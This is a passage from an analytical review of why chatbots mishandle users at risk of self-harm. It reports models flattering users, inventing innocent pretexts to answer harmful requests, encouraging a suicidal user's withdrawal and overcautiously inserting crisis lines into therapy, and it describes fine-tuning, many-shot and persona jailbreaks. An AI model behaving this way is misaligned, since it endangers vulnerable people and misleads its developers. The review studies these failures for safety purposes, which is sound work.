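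OpenAI described a public case of this in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 25 April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI said the updated model flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI thought this had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

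OpenAI's usual tests had not caught the update's sycophancy. Automated evaluations and trials with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and it released the update anyway.

GPT-4o's sycophancy was an extreme case of a common tendency. Cheng and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In their experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies higher and were more willing to use the model again. A developer that optimises for users' ratings would therefore tend to reinforce sycophancy.

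Agreeing with a despairing user could lead to harmful advice in a few steps. The person describes their situation as hopeless, or themselves as a burden. A reply that aims to validate them accepts the description along with the feeling. The description is then part of the text the model conditions on, so later replies start from it. If the person then asks for practical help, a helpful answer for someone whose situation really is hopeless is very different from one for someone in a crisis that may pass. This could happen even if the model detects the risk. Raters might also mark down the gentle challenge that a clinician would add, because it seems less supportive.

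A model's preference for completing tasks could have a similar effect even when the model doesn't agree with the user. Chatbots mostly do tasks, and training rewards them for completing those tasks. When someone at risk asks for a letter or a story, a model can acknowledge the distress in one sentence and still write the whole piece. This is consistent with the failures Transluce found on task requests.

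The reward model may also be least reliable in unusual situations. Kutasov and colleagues tried selecting training examples with the preference model that Anthropic used for Claude, and this worked even worse than the selection that had reduced misaligned actions to 15 per cent. They believe the preference model was poor at identifying good behaviour in those scenarios. A reward model trained on few conversations with people at risk could make similar mistakes when scoring such conversations.

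There is little direct evidence from self-harm contexts. OpenAI has published a case study of "undesirable validation", which is discussed in a later section. Goel and colleagues rarely found uncritical affirmation, but their single-message tests gave a model little chance to go along with someone over time. No one seems to have published an experiment comparing how two versions of a model, trained with different rewards for agreement, respond to people at risk.

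Recent failures also count against sycophancy as the main cause. Transluce found almost no open endorsement of suicide in newer models, but help with task requests had persisted. If models failed mostly because they agreed with users, we would expect endorsement to be common among the remaining failures. Developers may have trained away the most visible form of agreement while leaving the reward for completing tasks largely unchanged.

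### Later training that weakens earlier training

After safety training, developers usually go on to train models for mathematics, coding and other skills. Other companies may do the same with open models. Any of this later training can change the model's earlier behavior.

Shallow training would make those habits especially fragile. Qi and colleagues further trained the chat version of Llama 2 7B on 100 harmful examples and measured how often it then followed harmful instructions. The rate rose from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent after only six updates to the model, with the largest changes in the first few tokens of its replies. Six updates are far too few to teach a model the subject matter, so most of the knowledge must have been there already. (Some narrow training can also spread misbehaviour well beyond its subject, which the section on personas covers.)

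In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) found that training on harmless material greatly increased how often models gave harmful answers. They tested open models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters that various developers had trained further on mathematics, science or code to reason step by step. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 harmful requests, the original models gave harmful answers less than 5 per cent of the time, compared with 60 to 95 per cent for the reasoning versions.

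In many of these failures, the model's written reasoning supplied an innocent explanation that the user had never given, such as that the person was a researcher, a security professional or a writer, or that the question was hypothetical. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, because the model produces the kind of excuse that an attacker would otherwise have to provide. The behavior did not seem to come directly from the training examples, since the researchers didn't find the typical phrases in the data for one of the models, s1.1.

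In more than 85 per cent of the cases with such excuses, the models' reasoning correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. When asked to classify the requests, several of the models labelled 95 to 99 per cent of them as unsafe.

Yong and Bach measured how the excuses shifted the 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 along two directions, one for compliance and one for how harmful a request seemed. Across 102 cases, an excuse raised compliance by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9. When they had the model rewrite the sentence until it no longer contained an excuse, both measures barely changed. When they steered the model towards perceiving more harm just after it had made an excuse, it refused more often. The excuses therefore seem to contribute to the harmful answer rather than only justify it afterwards.

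The excuses don't explain the whole effect. They appeared in only about 20 to 60 per cent of the harmful answers, depending on the model. At the end of the user's prompt, before it had written any reasoning, s1.1 already scored much higher for compliance than its original version. Training on mathematics seems to have made the model more likely to comply in general, and the excuses added to that.

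When Yong and Bach describe the benchmark, they mention hate and discrimination, non-violent crimes, and illegal goods and services. They don't mention self-harm, and their main figures combine all the categories, so the results can't show whether models make the same excuses in self-harm contexts. The requests were also unambiguously harmful, so refusing was always correct. But when someone asks an ambiguous question about self-harm, assuming an innocent purpose is often right, since most people who ask are not at risk.

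Even a correct guess about the most likely purpose can lead to a dangerous answer. Suppose that 2 in 1,000 people who ask a certain question are at risk, and that people at risk are 50 times as likely as the others to have made a despairing remark earlier. Among those who made one, the odds of being at risk are

(2 / 998) × 50 ≈ 0.10

or a probability of about 9 per cent. A model that reasons its way to the likeliest explanation will still conclude that the person is probably fine, and about one time in eleven it will be wrong. What matters is whether the answer would be safe if the less likely explanation were true.

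The loss of safety in these models was easy to repair. When Yong and Bach added 50 examples of safety reasoning to the 1,000 science and puzzle problems used to train s1.1, the model refused more than 95 per cent of harmful requests and kept its reasoning ability. About 37 per cent of its safe answers still had an excuse in the reasoning, but the model refused anyway.

That result makes it less likely that commercial chatbots fail for this reason, because large developers already mix safety examples into later training. Kutasov and colleagues also found that their improvements survived later reinforcement learning. Later training could still explain some changes between versions, such as GPT-5.1 giving harmful replies more often than GPT-5, but so could a deliberate attempt to make the model refuse less often. The test scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

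### When cautious habits get in the way of treatment

Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* that safety training can make care worse, because it teaches models to reduce distress and offer reassurance even though some effective treatments require a patient to stay with painful material.

Their main example is prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. During one phase, the patient describes a traumatic memory in detail while the therapist helps them stay with it. Calming the patient too early can reinforce the avoidance the treatment is meant to overcome. The researchers gave four models 250 moments from simulated therapy sessions, and three AI judges scored the replies. In a second test, the models worked through 146 exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, in which a patient learns to question an unhelpful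 thought. The researchers then added a statement of distress, such as thoughts of self-harm, to 29 simple exercises.

The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The exposure therapy scores measure therapeutic appropriateness at the lowest and highest risk levels. The cognitive therapy scores are overall scores without and with the added distress.

| Model | Exposure: routine | Exposure: imminent risk | Cognitive: original | Cognitive: distress added |
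|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.93 | 0.74 |

Nearly all the replies in exposure therapy acknowledged the patient's distress, including most of the ones that handled it badly. Models often interrupted patients as they recounted a memory to direct their attention back to the room, and the judges flagged 274 cases in which a model inappropriately brought up crisis lines or emergency services. In 49 cases, Gemini responded to a memory as if it were happening now. These look like stock responses to signs of distress, given with little regard for its cause.

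The examples are persuasive, but the scores are weak evidence for the size of the effect. Only six of the 250 exposure scenarios involved imminent risk. With three judges, each figure in that column comes from 18 verdicts, so a single verdict changes it by almost 0.06. The judges' appropriateness ratings also differed sharply, averaging 0.52 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.90 for GPT-5.4. No clinicians checked the ratings, and another table in the paper lists Sonnet's score at imminent risk as 0.33 instead of 0.72.

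Qwen and Gemini lost more than half their score in exposure therapy and almost nothing in cognitive therapy, so the results don't support Suhas and colleagues' claim that the models rank the same in both treatments. The instructions may partly explain this difference, since in the cognitive exercises the researchers told the models not to add crisis resources unless the patient described imminent danger.

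Some of what the researchers count as interference may be good care. When a patient in a cognitive exercise mentioned thoughts of self-harm, Sonnet typically acknowledged this, completed the exercise, and then asked about safety. This lowered its score for avoiding unnecessary safety content from 0.99 to 0.61, though many clinicians would want a therapist to ask. GPT-OSS-20B instead left many exercises unfinished, sometimes stopping mid-sentence. The researchers attribute this to safety training, but a limit on reply length could produce the same result.

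The study also has no comparison that isolates safety training. Qwen and Gemini could have failed in exposure therapy because they have little information about the treatment, or because they learned from pretraining to calm someone who is upset, as ordinary people do. To separate these causes from the effect of safety training, researchers would need to give the same sessions to versions of one model that differ only in their safety training.

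## Why long conversations fail more often

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. It gave no figures. Microsoft had already temporarily capped the length of sessions with its Bing chatbot in 2023, after acknowledging that longer conversations were more likely to stray from the intended tone (Morrin, 2026, *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*).

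When a model answers safely at first and gives a harmful answer many messages later, it may have become less safe as the conversation went on. Or it may have been just as likely to fail at every message, and a long conversation gave it more chances to do so.

### More chances to fail, or a higher chance each time

If every reply has the same independent chance p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in n turns is

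1 − (1 − p)^n

If each turn independently has a 1 per cent chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in a 100-turn conversation is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent, even though the model is no more likely to fail on the last turn than on the first.

True degradation means that p itself rises. Suppose it starts at 0.02 per cent and goes up by the same amount every turn, reaching 2 per cent on turn 100. The table compares the two cases.

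| Chance of at least one failure (%) | Constant 1% | Rising from 0.02% to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Turns 1 to 10 | 9.6 | 1.1 |
| Turns 91 to 100 | 9.6 | 17.5 |
| All 100 turns | 63.4 | 63.8 |

Measuring the failure rate at each turn can distinguish these cases, but counting how many long conversations go wrong can't, because the totals are almost the same.

Even if the failure rate per turn rises during a conversation, that doesn't prove the model has degraded, because later messages may be harder to answer well. People often disclose more as they go on, and those in the most distress may talk the longest. The cleanest test is to keep the final message fixed and change only what comes before it.

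Real failures aren't independent either. If half of all users faced a 2 per cent chance of a failure on every turn and the other half faced none, the average would still be 1 per cent, but only 43 per cent of 100-turn conversations would contain one.

If long conversations fail more often only because they contain more replies, each with some chance of being harmful, developers need to lower the failure rate across all replies or catch the harmful ones with a classifier. If the model gets worse as a conversation goes on, good results on short conversations are weak evidence about long ones, and developers have to find out what changes along the way.

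### What OpenAI has reported since

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published two months after the acknowledgement, describes a new set of long conversations that it chose because models were likely to fail on them. OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95 per cent reliable in longer conversations.

OpenAI also published a chart of how models responded to requests for self-harm instructions. According to Morrin, the test ran to 40 turns. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the number of earlier messages rose, while the October version stayed more stable. Because the chart breaks the results down by the number of earlier messages, this is some evidence that the older model truly got worse as conversations went on. The evidence would be stronger if the requests were equally difficult at every point in the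 conversation, which the post does not specify.

The post also does not define reliability. A figure of 95 per cent could mean that one conversation in 20 went wrong. It could also mean that 95 per cent of replies were acceptable, in which case about 87 per cent of 40-turn conversations would contain at least one bad reply if failures were independent.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that, with a further update in May, "safe-response performance improved by 50%" in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. It doesn't give the starting rate. If the share of safe replies grew by half, it was at most two-thirds before the update, since it can't exceed 100 per cent. If OpenAI instead meant that failures fell by half, the starting rate could have been anything. The company designed these tests to be hard, so neither reading gives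 the rate in ordinary use.

In August 2026, results on one test got worse after earlier progress. OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports a test in which simulated users try to draw out bad replies and adapt to what the model writes. In the self-harm conversations, 96.7 per cent of the previous ChatGPT model's messages complied with policy, compared with 90.1 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The failure rate per message therefore tripled, from 3.3 to 9.9 per cent. If failures were independent, the chance of at least one in 20 replies would rise from 49 to 88 per cent.

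OpenAI saw no matching increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model with real users, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. A month later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in the same kind of test. These scores average over whole conversations, so they can't show whether either model gets worse as a conversation goes on.

### The same statement at different depths

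The best test of true degradation comes from Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*. They inserted 400 clinician-checked statements, some expressing suicidal thoughts and some not, into five psychotherapy transcripts and three synthetic ones, at depths from 0 to 200 speaker turns. Forty-nine models and eight clinicians then judged whether each statement expressed suicidal thoughts. Because the statements stayed the same, a decline in detection with depth can't come from people disclosing harder things later.

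The researchers measured performance with F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Suppose 100 statements express suicidal thoughts. A model that detects 90 of them and wrongly flags 10 others has an F1 of 180/200, or 0.90. If it detects only 70 and still wrongly flags 10 others, its F1 falls to 140/180, or 0.78.

F1 fell in every model family as conversations got longer. Larger and newer models scored higher but still declined. The clinicians averaged 0.86 both at the start and at 200 turns. Despite the decline, eight of the nine proprietary models still beat the clinicians' average at 200 turns.

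Kalinich and colleagues tested the 12 best models again after up to 1,500 turns of different kinds of conversation. The content of the earlier conversation, not its length alone, explained the changes in F1. F1 dropped most after adversarial text, apparently a many-shot jailbreak, which fills the conversation with examples of a model complying with harmful requests.

Restating the task instructions raised F1 by a median of 0.12 in the therapy transcripts, recovering 89 per cent of what the models had lost. In the adversarial conversations, it raised F1 by 0.08 and recovered 38 per cent. The original losses were therefore probably about 0.13 and 0.21 respectively, although medians don't combine exactly.

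So detection does get worse in longer conversations, at least when a model is explicitly told to look for suicidal thoughts. A chatbot in an ordinary conversation has to notice them while doing something else, and then decide how to respond. The therapy transcripts also contain only what therapists and clients said, so they can't show how a model's earlier replies affect its later ones.

### When the content of the conversation does the damage

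Aquilina and colleagues simulated pairs of conversations of the same length, one with a delusional belief and one without. They based their 30 fictional users on 40 reported cases in which chatbots had reinforced delusions. Every conversation had 16 turns, and thoughts of harm appeared only in the last four. Both versions opened with identical messages, and distress rose on the same schedule.

Models referred the user to help up to 4.5 times less often when the delusional belief was present. The drop was associated with how far the model had accepted the user's premises over the conversation, not with how warmly it had responded to their feelings.

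Among the weaker models, Llama 3.3 70B validated delusional content in 41 per cent of turns, and three smaller open models did so in 53 to 61 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 stayed below 5 per cent, and neither enabled harm in the basic version of the test. Processing 16 turns of text therefore does not inevitably cause this failure. But the experiment has no version in which the user discloses self-harm near the start, so it can't show how much a longer build-up adds.

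*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar build-up across a wider range of users. Its system, SIM-VAIL, combines five vulnerabilities, including depression and mania, with six things a user might want, such as validation of a belief or permission to do something risky. Each of the 30 resulting users talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations. Conversations lasted at most 10 turns, with a median of eight. A model judge scored every turn from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour.

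The scores tended to rise as conversations went on, fastest for users with mania or psychosis and more gradually for those with depression. The scores followed four patterns: some stayed low, some climbed steadily, some jumped after the first turn and stayed high, and some rose and then fell.

Weilnhammer and colleagues think a feedback loop often causes the rise in failures. For example, a depressed user blames themselves, the chatbot treats this as understandable, and the user feels understood but withdraws further. The next message is more hopeless, and the chatbot validates that too. No single reply has to be much worse than the last. When a simulated user with depression wanted the chatbot to treat suffering as admirable, the chatbot's replies shifted towards enabling self-harm.

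This is weaker evidence of degradation than the transcript benchmark, because the simulated user adapted to the chatbot's replies. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played the user with instructions to probe for failures, and it could rewind a conversation. Later replies may have been worse because the simulated user's messages became better at provoking bad ones. The simulated user could also end a conversation early, and the statistical test of the trend appears to use about 8,100 turns, although the conversations contained only 6,367. If the analysis filled in scores for turns that never took place, the way it did so could have affected the trend.

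The scores also measure concerning behaviour in general. The researchers instructed the simulated users not to ask directly for self-harm instructions, so the study shows more about how a chatbot can drift towards encouragement than about how it comes to supply information.

*TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) used user messages fixed in advance, so the user could not adapt to the model's replies. The study concerns medical guidance for people who intend to treat a serious illness themselves, not self-harm. Jamil and Schmitt wrote 500 scripts of three user messages each and sent them to eight models, producing 4,000 conversations. The user stated the intention in the first message and pursued the same aim in the next two. A reply counted as unsafe if it gave guidance the person could act on, even if it also contained a warning. Two physicians labelled 400 of the conversations, and the study's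 automated judge agreed with them on 94.3 per cent of replies.

The unsafe rate was 26.4 per cent on the first turn, 63.0 per cent on the second and 53.1 per cent on the third. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe reply, 61.4 per cent later contained an unsafe one. This figure was 24.4 per cent for Grok 4.3 and 96.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Having more chances to fail doesn't fully explain these results. If each of the three replies had an independent 26.4 per cent chance of being unsafe, about 60 per cent of conversations would contain an unsafe reply, but 71.6 per cent did. At the rates observed for the three replies, independent failures would have affected 87 per cent of conversations, so failures must also have clustered in the same conversations.

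Depth may not have caused the increase. The second and third messages made different requests from the first, and a model might answer them just as readily at the start of a conversation. The fall in failures on the third turn also doesn't fit a steady decline in safety. Jamil and Schmitt could separate the effect of depth from that of the request by putting the later requests first, with the same statement of intent.

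Most test conversations are shorter than the ones that worry clinicians. Morrin notes that multi-turn tests tend to use about five turns, while harmful conversations can run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks.

### What might change inside the model

As a conversation grows, the model conditions on more text, which changes its activations. Its parameters, the numbers learned in training, stay the same, so safety training doesn't literally wear off. Researchers have proposed several reasons why a longer text might lead to a less safe reply. The studies above measured what models wrote or how they classified statements, so they offer only behavioural evidence for these explanations.

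**Distant instructions may lose influence.** In a language model, a mechanism called attention weights how much each earlier piece of text contributes to the next one. The weights sum to one, so each new message can reduce the system prompt's share. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 200-token system prompt would get 20 per cent of it in a conversation of 1,000 tokens and 0.4 per cent in one of 50,000. Real models concentrate their attention, so the actual loss could be much smaller.

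This explanation predicts the recovery that Kalinich and colleagues saw when they restated the instructions. But restating an instruction both moves it closer to the end of the conversation and reminds the model of the task, and either could have helped. The explanation also applies only to written instructions, because habits from safety training have no position in the text and so can't become distant.

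An internal test would measure how much an instruction shifts the model's activations at different points in a conversation. Goel and colleagues found that a clinicians' protocol lowered the projection on the refusal direction, but they used single posts. Their result supports the idea that instructions act on this direction, but not that the effect fades as a conversation gets longer.

**Early cues may lose their influence.** A despairing remark on turn 3 may have little effect on the model's response at turn 60. In an experiment by Peart and colleagues, most models did much worse when signs of distress were scattered through a conversation, which gives some support to this explanation.

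Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, compared three ways of presenting the same user messages to ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao, a chatbot from ByteDance. They wrote eight five-message sequences in which suicide risk increased. In the first condition, the model received only the current message. In the second, it received all the user's messages so far in a single prompt, with an instruction to consider everything. In the third, the conversation proceeded normally. Human raters judged whether the model recommended suitable real-world help by the latest acceptable turn.

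It did so in 10 of 24 cases when given only the current message, 21 of 24 when the messages were gathered together, and 12 of 24 in a normal conversation. So the earlier messages helped very little in a conversation unless something drew the model's attention to them. The conversations were only five turns long, so the distance between messages is very unlikely to be the reason. The models seem to have failed to combine readily available information.

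The instruction to consider everything may account for much of the gap between gathered messages and a normal conversation. The normal conversations also contained the models' own replies, and Liu and colleagues say their design can't isolate the effect of those replies. ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no such gap, but eight sequences are too few to say much about any one model.

OpenAI's May update includes a measure to keep cues from being lost between conversations. A separate model writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT receives them when they are relevant to a serious risk. OpenAI reports that, with GPT-5.5 Instant, safe replies improved by 39 per cent in suicide and self-harm cases that spanned several conversations. The update also changed how the company trained the model to use such context, so the notes may account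 for only part of the improvement.

Probes could show whether the model loses an early disclosure or retains it without using it. If a probe like those of Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros could still detect the disclosure from the activations 60 turns later, just before a harmful reply, then the model would not have lost it. They applied their probes only to isolated posts, so their results support neither possibility.

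**Safety training may have used mostly short exchanges.** A model that learned to respond carefully in short conversations may not do so at turn 80, which is the coverage problem from the previous section applied to length. The improvement between the August and October versions of GPT-5 suggests that developers can train away at least some of this weakness. OpenAI has not said how long the conversations in its safety training were, so the improvement doesn't show that short training examples caused the weakness.

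The transcript benchmark is some evidence against this explanation as the main cause of poor detection. Restating the instructions recovered most of the loss without any new training, so the models already had the necessary skill that far into a transcript. But training may not have taught them to use it without a reminder.

Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base versions token by token. Researchers could test whether safety training has less effect later in a conversation by making the same comparison at the opening of the first reply, the tenth and the hundredth. If the difference shrank with each turn, the model would be behaving more like one with no safety training. Qi and colleagues measured the difference only within single replies, so their data are not evidence that it shrinks across turns.

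**Earlier turns may act as evidence of how the conversation should continue.** The model was pretrained to predict text, and a conversation in which the assistant has repeatedly accepted dark premises is more likely to continue with acceptance than with a sudden objection.

A simple calculation shows how small concessions could add up. Suppose that a conversation could come from either a careful assistant or a compliant one, with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the careful one. Suppose also that each accommodating reply is 1.5 times as likely to come from the compliant assistant. After 10 such replies, the odds of the compliant assistant are

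(1 / 99) × 1.5^10 ≈ 0.58

or a probability of about 37 per cent. After 20 replies it is about 97 per cent. Models don't literally carry out this calculation, but one that predicts text well should behave somewhat like this. Sycophancy could supply the first few accommodating replies, and the conversation itself would do the rest.

This explanation is consistent with two results that length alone doesn't explain: the large drop in detection after adversarial text, and the link Aquilina and colleagues found between accepted premises and missing interventions. The TAF-MED results fit it less well. A refusal on the first turn should make a refusal on the second more likely, yet more than half of the conversations that began safely had turned unsafe by the second turn. Of 2,521 conversations with an unsafe second reply, 495 had a safe third one. If this explanation is right, a model's earlier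 replies influence what it writes next, but a new request can easily outweigh them.

Researchers could test this idea directly by keeping all of a user's messages and replacing the model's earlier replies with more careful ones. If the final reply became safer, the earlier replies must have contributed to the failure. Of the four explanations, this one has the most relevant internal measurement, since researchers have tracked how a model's activations drift along a direction called the Assistant Axis as a conversation goes on.

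## Departing from the assistant persona

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text by many kinds of people, including counsellors, cynics and fictional villains. Later training teaches it to write as one character, a helpful assistant. The persona hypothesis is that much of a model's good conduct depends on the model writing as that character. If a conversation or further training moves the model towards a different character, it may stop responding with care, even though its knowledge has not changed.

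A departure from the assistant persona would explain why some bad replies go wrong in several ways at once. In one conversation, a chatbot may stop suggesting other people to talk to, claim a special bond with the user and agree that their life is hopeless. A missed cue or a weak refusal signal doesn't obviously produce that combination.

The assistant may also be a vague character to begin with. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises an argument by the writer Nostalgebraist that developers never define the assistant coherently, so the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training data.

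### Mapping the characters a model can play

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the assistant character in the activations of three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They worked in four steps:

1. They listed 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each.
2. Under every prompt, the model answered the same 240 questions, giving 1,200 replies per role. One question asked how it viewed people who take credit for others' work.
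3. A judge model sorted the replies by whether the model had taken on the role fully, partly or not at all.
4. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations across the replies to get a role vector. A role that a model played both fully and partly could have two vectors, so each model had between 377 and 463.

They then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. In all three models, the first component ran from theatrical or fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as reviewer and consultant. On a scale where the most extreme roles score 0 and 1, the default assistant was 0.03 from one end of this component. On the next nine components, it was somewhere in the middle.

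This suggested a simpler measure, the Assistant Axis, which is a difference of means like the refusal direction:

v = a − m

Here a is the average activation when the model answers as itself, and m is the average of the vectors for fully played roles. A reply with a high projection on v resembles the model's usual replies, and one with a low projection resembles role-play.

Steering the models away from the assistant end made them more likely to claim another identity. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and the user asked where it came from, it normally said it was a language model. After steering, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, poetic prose.

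Some of the assistant character seems to come from pretraining. The researchers steered two base models along the axis and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". When steered towards the assistant end, the completions described more helpers, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer people with a spiritual purpose.

However, the axis describes only part of what happens in a model. The components that distinguish characters accounted for 19 to 34 per cent of the variation in activations across ordinary chat replies. Much of the rest probably reflects the subject and wording of the replies.

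### Which messages cause drift

Lu and colleagues tested whether models leave the assistant character without being told to. They had other language models play users in four kinds of conversation, each up to 15 turns long. The three models being tested stayed close to the assistant end during coding and writing help, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. This happened with all three language models that played the user.

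Low projections tended to follow emotional disclosures, pressure on the model to reflect on its own nature, demands that it describe its experiences, and requests for writing in a particular voice. Technical questions and requests for editing or practical instructions kept projections high.

The user's latest message predicted 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The position therefore seems to depend mostly on what the user has just written, and less on where the model was before. This doesn't fit the idea that a model gradually moves away from the assistant character and can't return to it.

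In one of the paper's case studies, the projection fell when the user told Qwen to play a broker of inside information. It returned to the assistant range after a series of ordinary requests for explanations. Qwen had complied with the earlier harmful requests, but it refused the next one in half of the reruns.

Transluce found that the remaining failures in newer models mostly begin with task requests, which is a difficulty for the persona hypothesis because practical requests tend to keep a model in its assistant character. A model could help someone with a farewell note while still acting as an eager assistant. Drift from the persona seems to explain encouragement better than practical help. Requests for fiction could keep a model in its assistant character or draw it away, since fiction is a task but often calls for writing in someone else's voice.

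The evidence that drift leads to harmful replies comes from a separate experiment. Lu and colleagues put the models into 275 roles, had them answer an unrelated question, and then sent one of 440 harmful requests. Models complied more often when their first reply was further from the assistant end of the axis, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Position on the axis therefore accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation in compliance (the squared correlations).

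The type of character also mattered. The angel and the demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. Leaving the assistant character therefore seems to make harmful replies possible but not inevitable.

One experiment shows that emotional disclosures move models along the axis, and another shows that models given roles far from the assistant persona comply with more harmful requests. Neither shows that the drift caused by distress raises the rate of harmful replies to people in distress. A model that has become warmer and more informal after a disclosure may be in a very different state from one playing a demon, even if both have the same projection on the axis.

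### The conversation with Llama 3.3 70B

The most direct evidence for that link is a simulated conversation in which a user in emotional distress grew attached to Llama 3.3 70B. The model was cautious at first and described its role as providing assistance, but later it claimed that its relationship with the user was special. The model's projection on the Assistant Axis slowly fell.

Towards the end, the user said they no longer wanted to talk to anyone else, and then that they wanted to leave the world behind. Llama's reply encouraged this instead of treating it as an emergency, though it gave no dangerous information.

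Qwen 3 32B failed in a similar way with a user who was afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience. It presented itself as a companion who would always be there, supported the user's withdrawal from other people, and missed a possible allusion to suicide.

Lu and colleagues then reran both conversations with the same user messages but kept the projection from falling too low. This time, both models suggested that the user contact other people, and Llama treated the user's suicidal statements as signs of serious distress.

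### Activation capping

The method they used is called activation capping. With v scaled to length one, it changes each activation h as follows:

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here τ is the lowest allowed projection. If the projection is above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to τ.

Take v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 4. An activation of (5, 5) has a projection of 7, so it stays as it is. An activation of (2, 1) has a projection of 2, which is 2 too low, and becomes

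(2, 1) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, 2.6)

The new projection is 0.6 × 3.2 + 0.8 × 2.6 = 4, and everything perpendicular to v is unchanged. Ordinary steering would have shifted both activations, including the one already in the normal range.

The researchers set τ close to the default assistant's average projection and applied the cap simultaneously to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested it on 1,100 persona jailbreaks, which are prompts instructing a model to become a character who would comply with harmful requests. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent. Scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall, and some rose slightly.

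These jailbreaks worked 65 to 89 per cent of the time on the unmodified models, so a 60 per cent reduction would still leave 26 to 35 per cent succeeding. The researchers seem to have chosen the layers and threshold using the same tests, which may make the trade-off look a little better than it would on new tests. The 60 per cent figure is for deliberate attacks, and nobody has measured how much capping reduces harmful replies across many conversations with people at risk.

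The cap may also need recalibrating for each language. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) computed a separate axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. Cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, compared with 0.97 between two independent English versions. In all 30 other languages, the model's ordinary state fell below the English threshold on average. A developer who used the English cap everywhere would therefore alter normal replies in those languages, with effects on crisis conversations that no one has tested.

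### How much the case study can prove

One conversation can't show how often this failure happens. The researchers were looking for conversations that might go wrong, and they used a simulated user. Llama 3.3 70B dates from 2024, and the researchers note that none of their three models was a frontier model or used written reasoning.

Safer replies under capping don't prove that drift caused the original failure, because capping pushes the model towards a state associated with careful behaviour and might improve a reply whatever had made it unsafe. The user's messages also became more desperate as the conversation went on, which could have lowered the projection and, separately, made a good reply harder to write.

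The replay also applied the cap from the first message onward, so the model's earlier replies were safer too. The final reply could have improved because the transcript leading up to it contained no claims of a special relationship. Researchers could test this by keeping the original transcript and capping only the last reply. Capping along a random direction would be another useful control.

*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that restoring the projection does not always restore the behaviour. The study gave models either part of a real coding session or meaningless filler of the same length, then asked questions such as what their favourite programming language was. After the real sessions, many models expressed personal preferences that they would normally disclaim. In Qwen 3 32B, steering along the Assistant Axis raised the projection again but made the replies slightly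 less like those of the usual assistant. The study measured changes in style, which were not dangerous in themselves.

*ContextEcho* also tested much newer models and, on a scale from 0 to 3, measured a shift in style of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6. Across 57 sessions, the shift was usually present at the first checkpoint and did not grow. Its size depended heavily on which model judged the replies, so the differences between models are more informative than the absolute scores. Opus 5 shifted most in this test but did best when Peart and colleagues scattered signs of distress through a conversation, which suggests that a change in style is a poor guide to how a model treats someone at risk.

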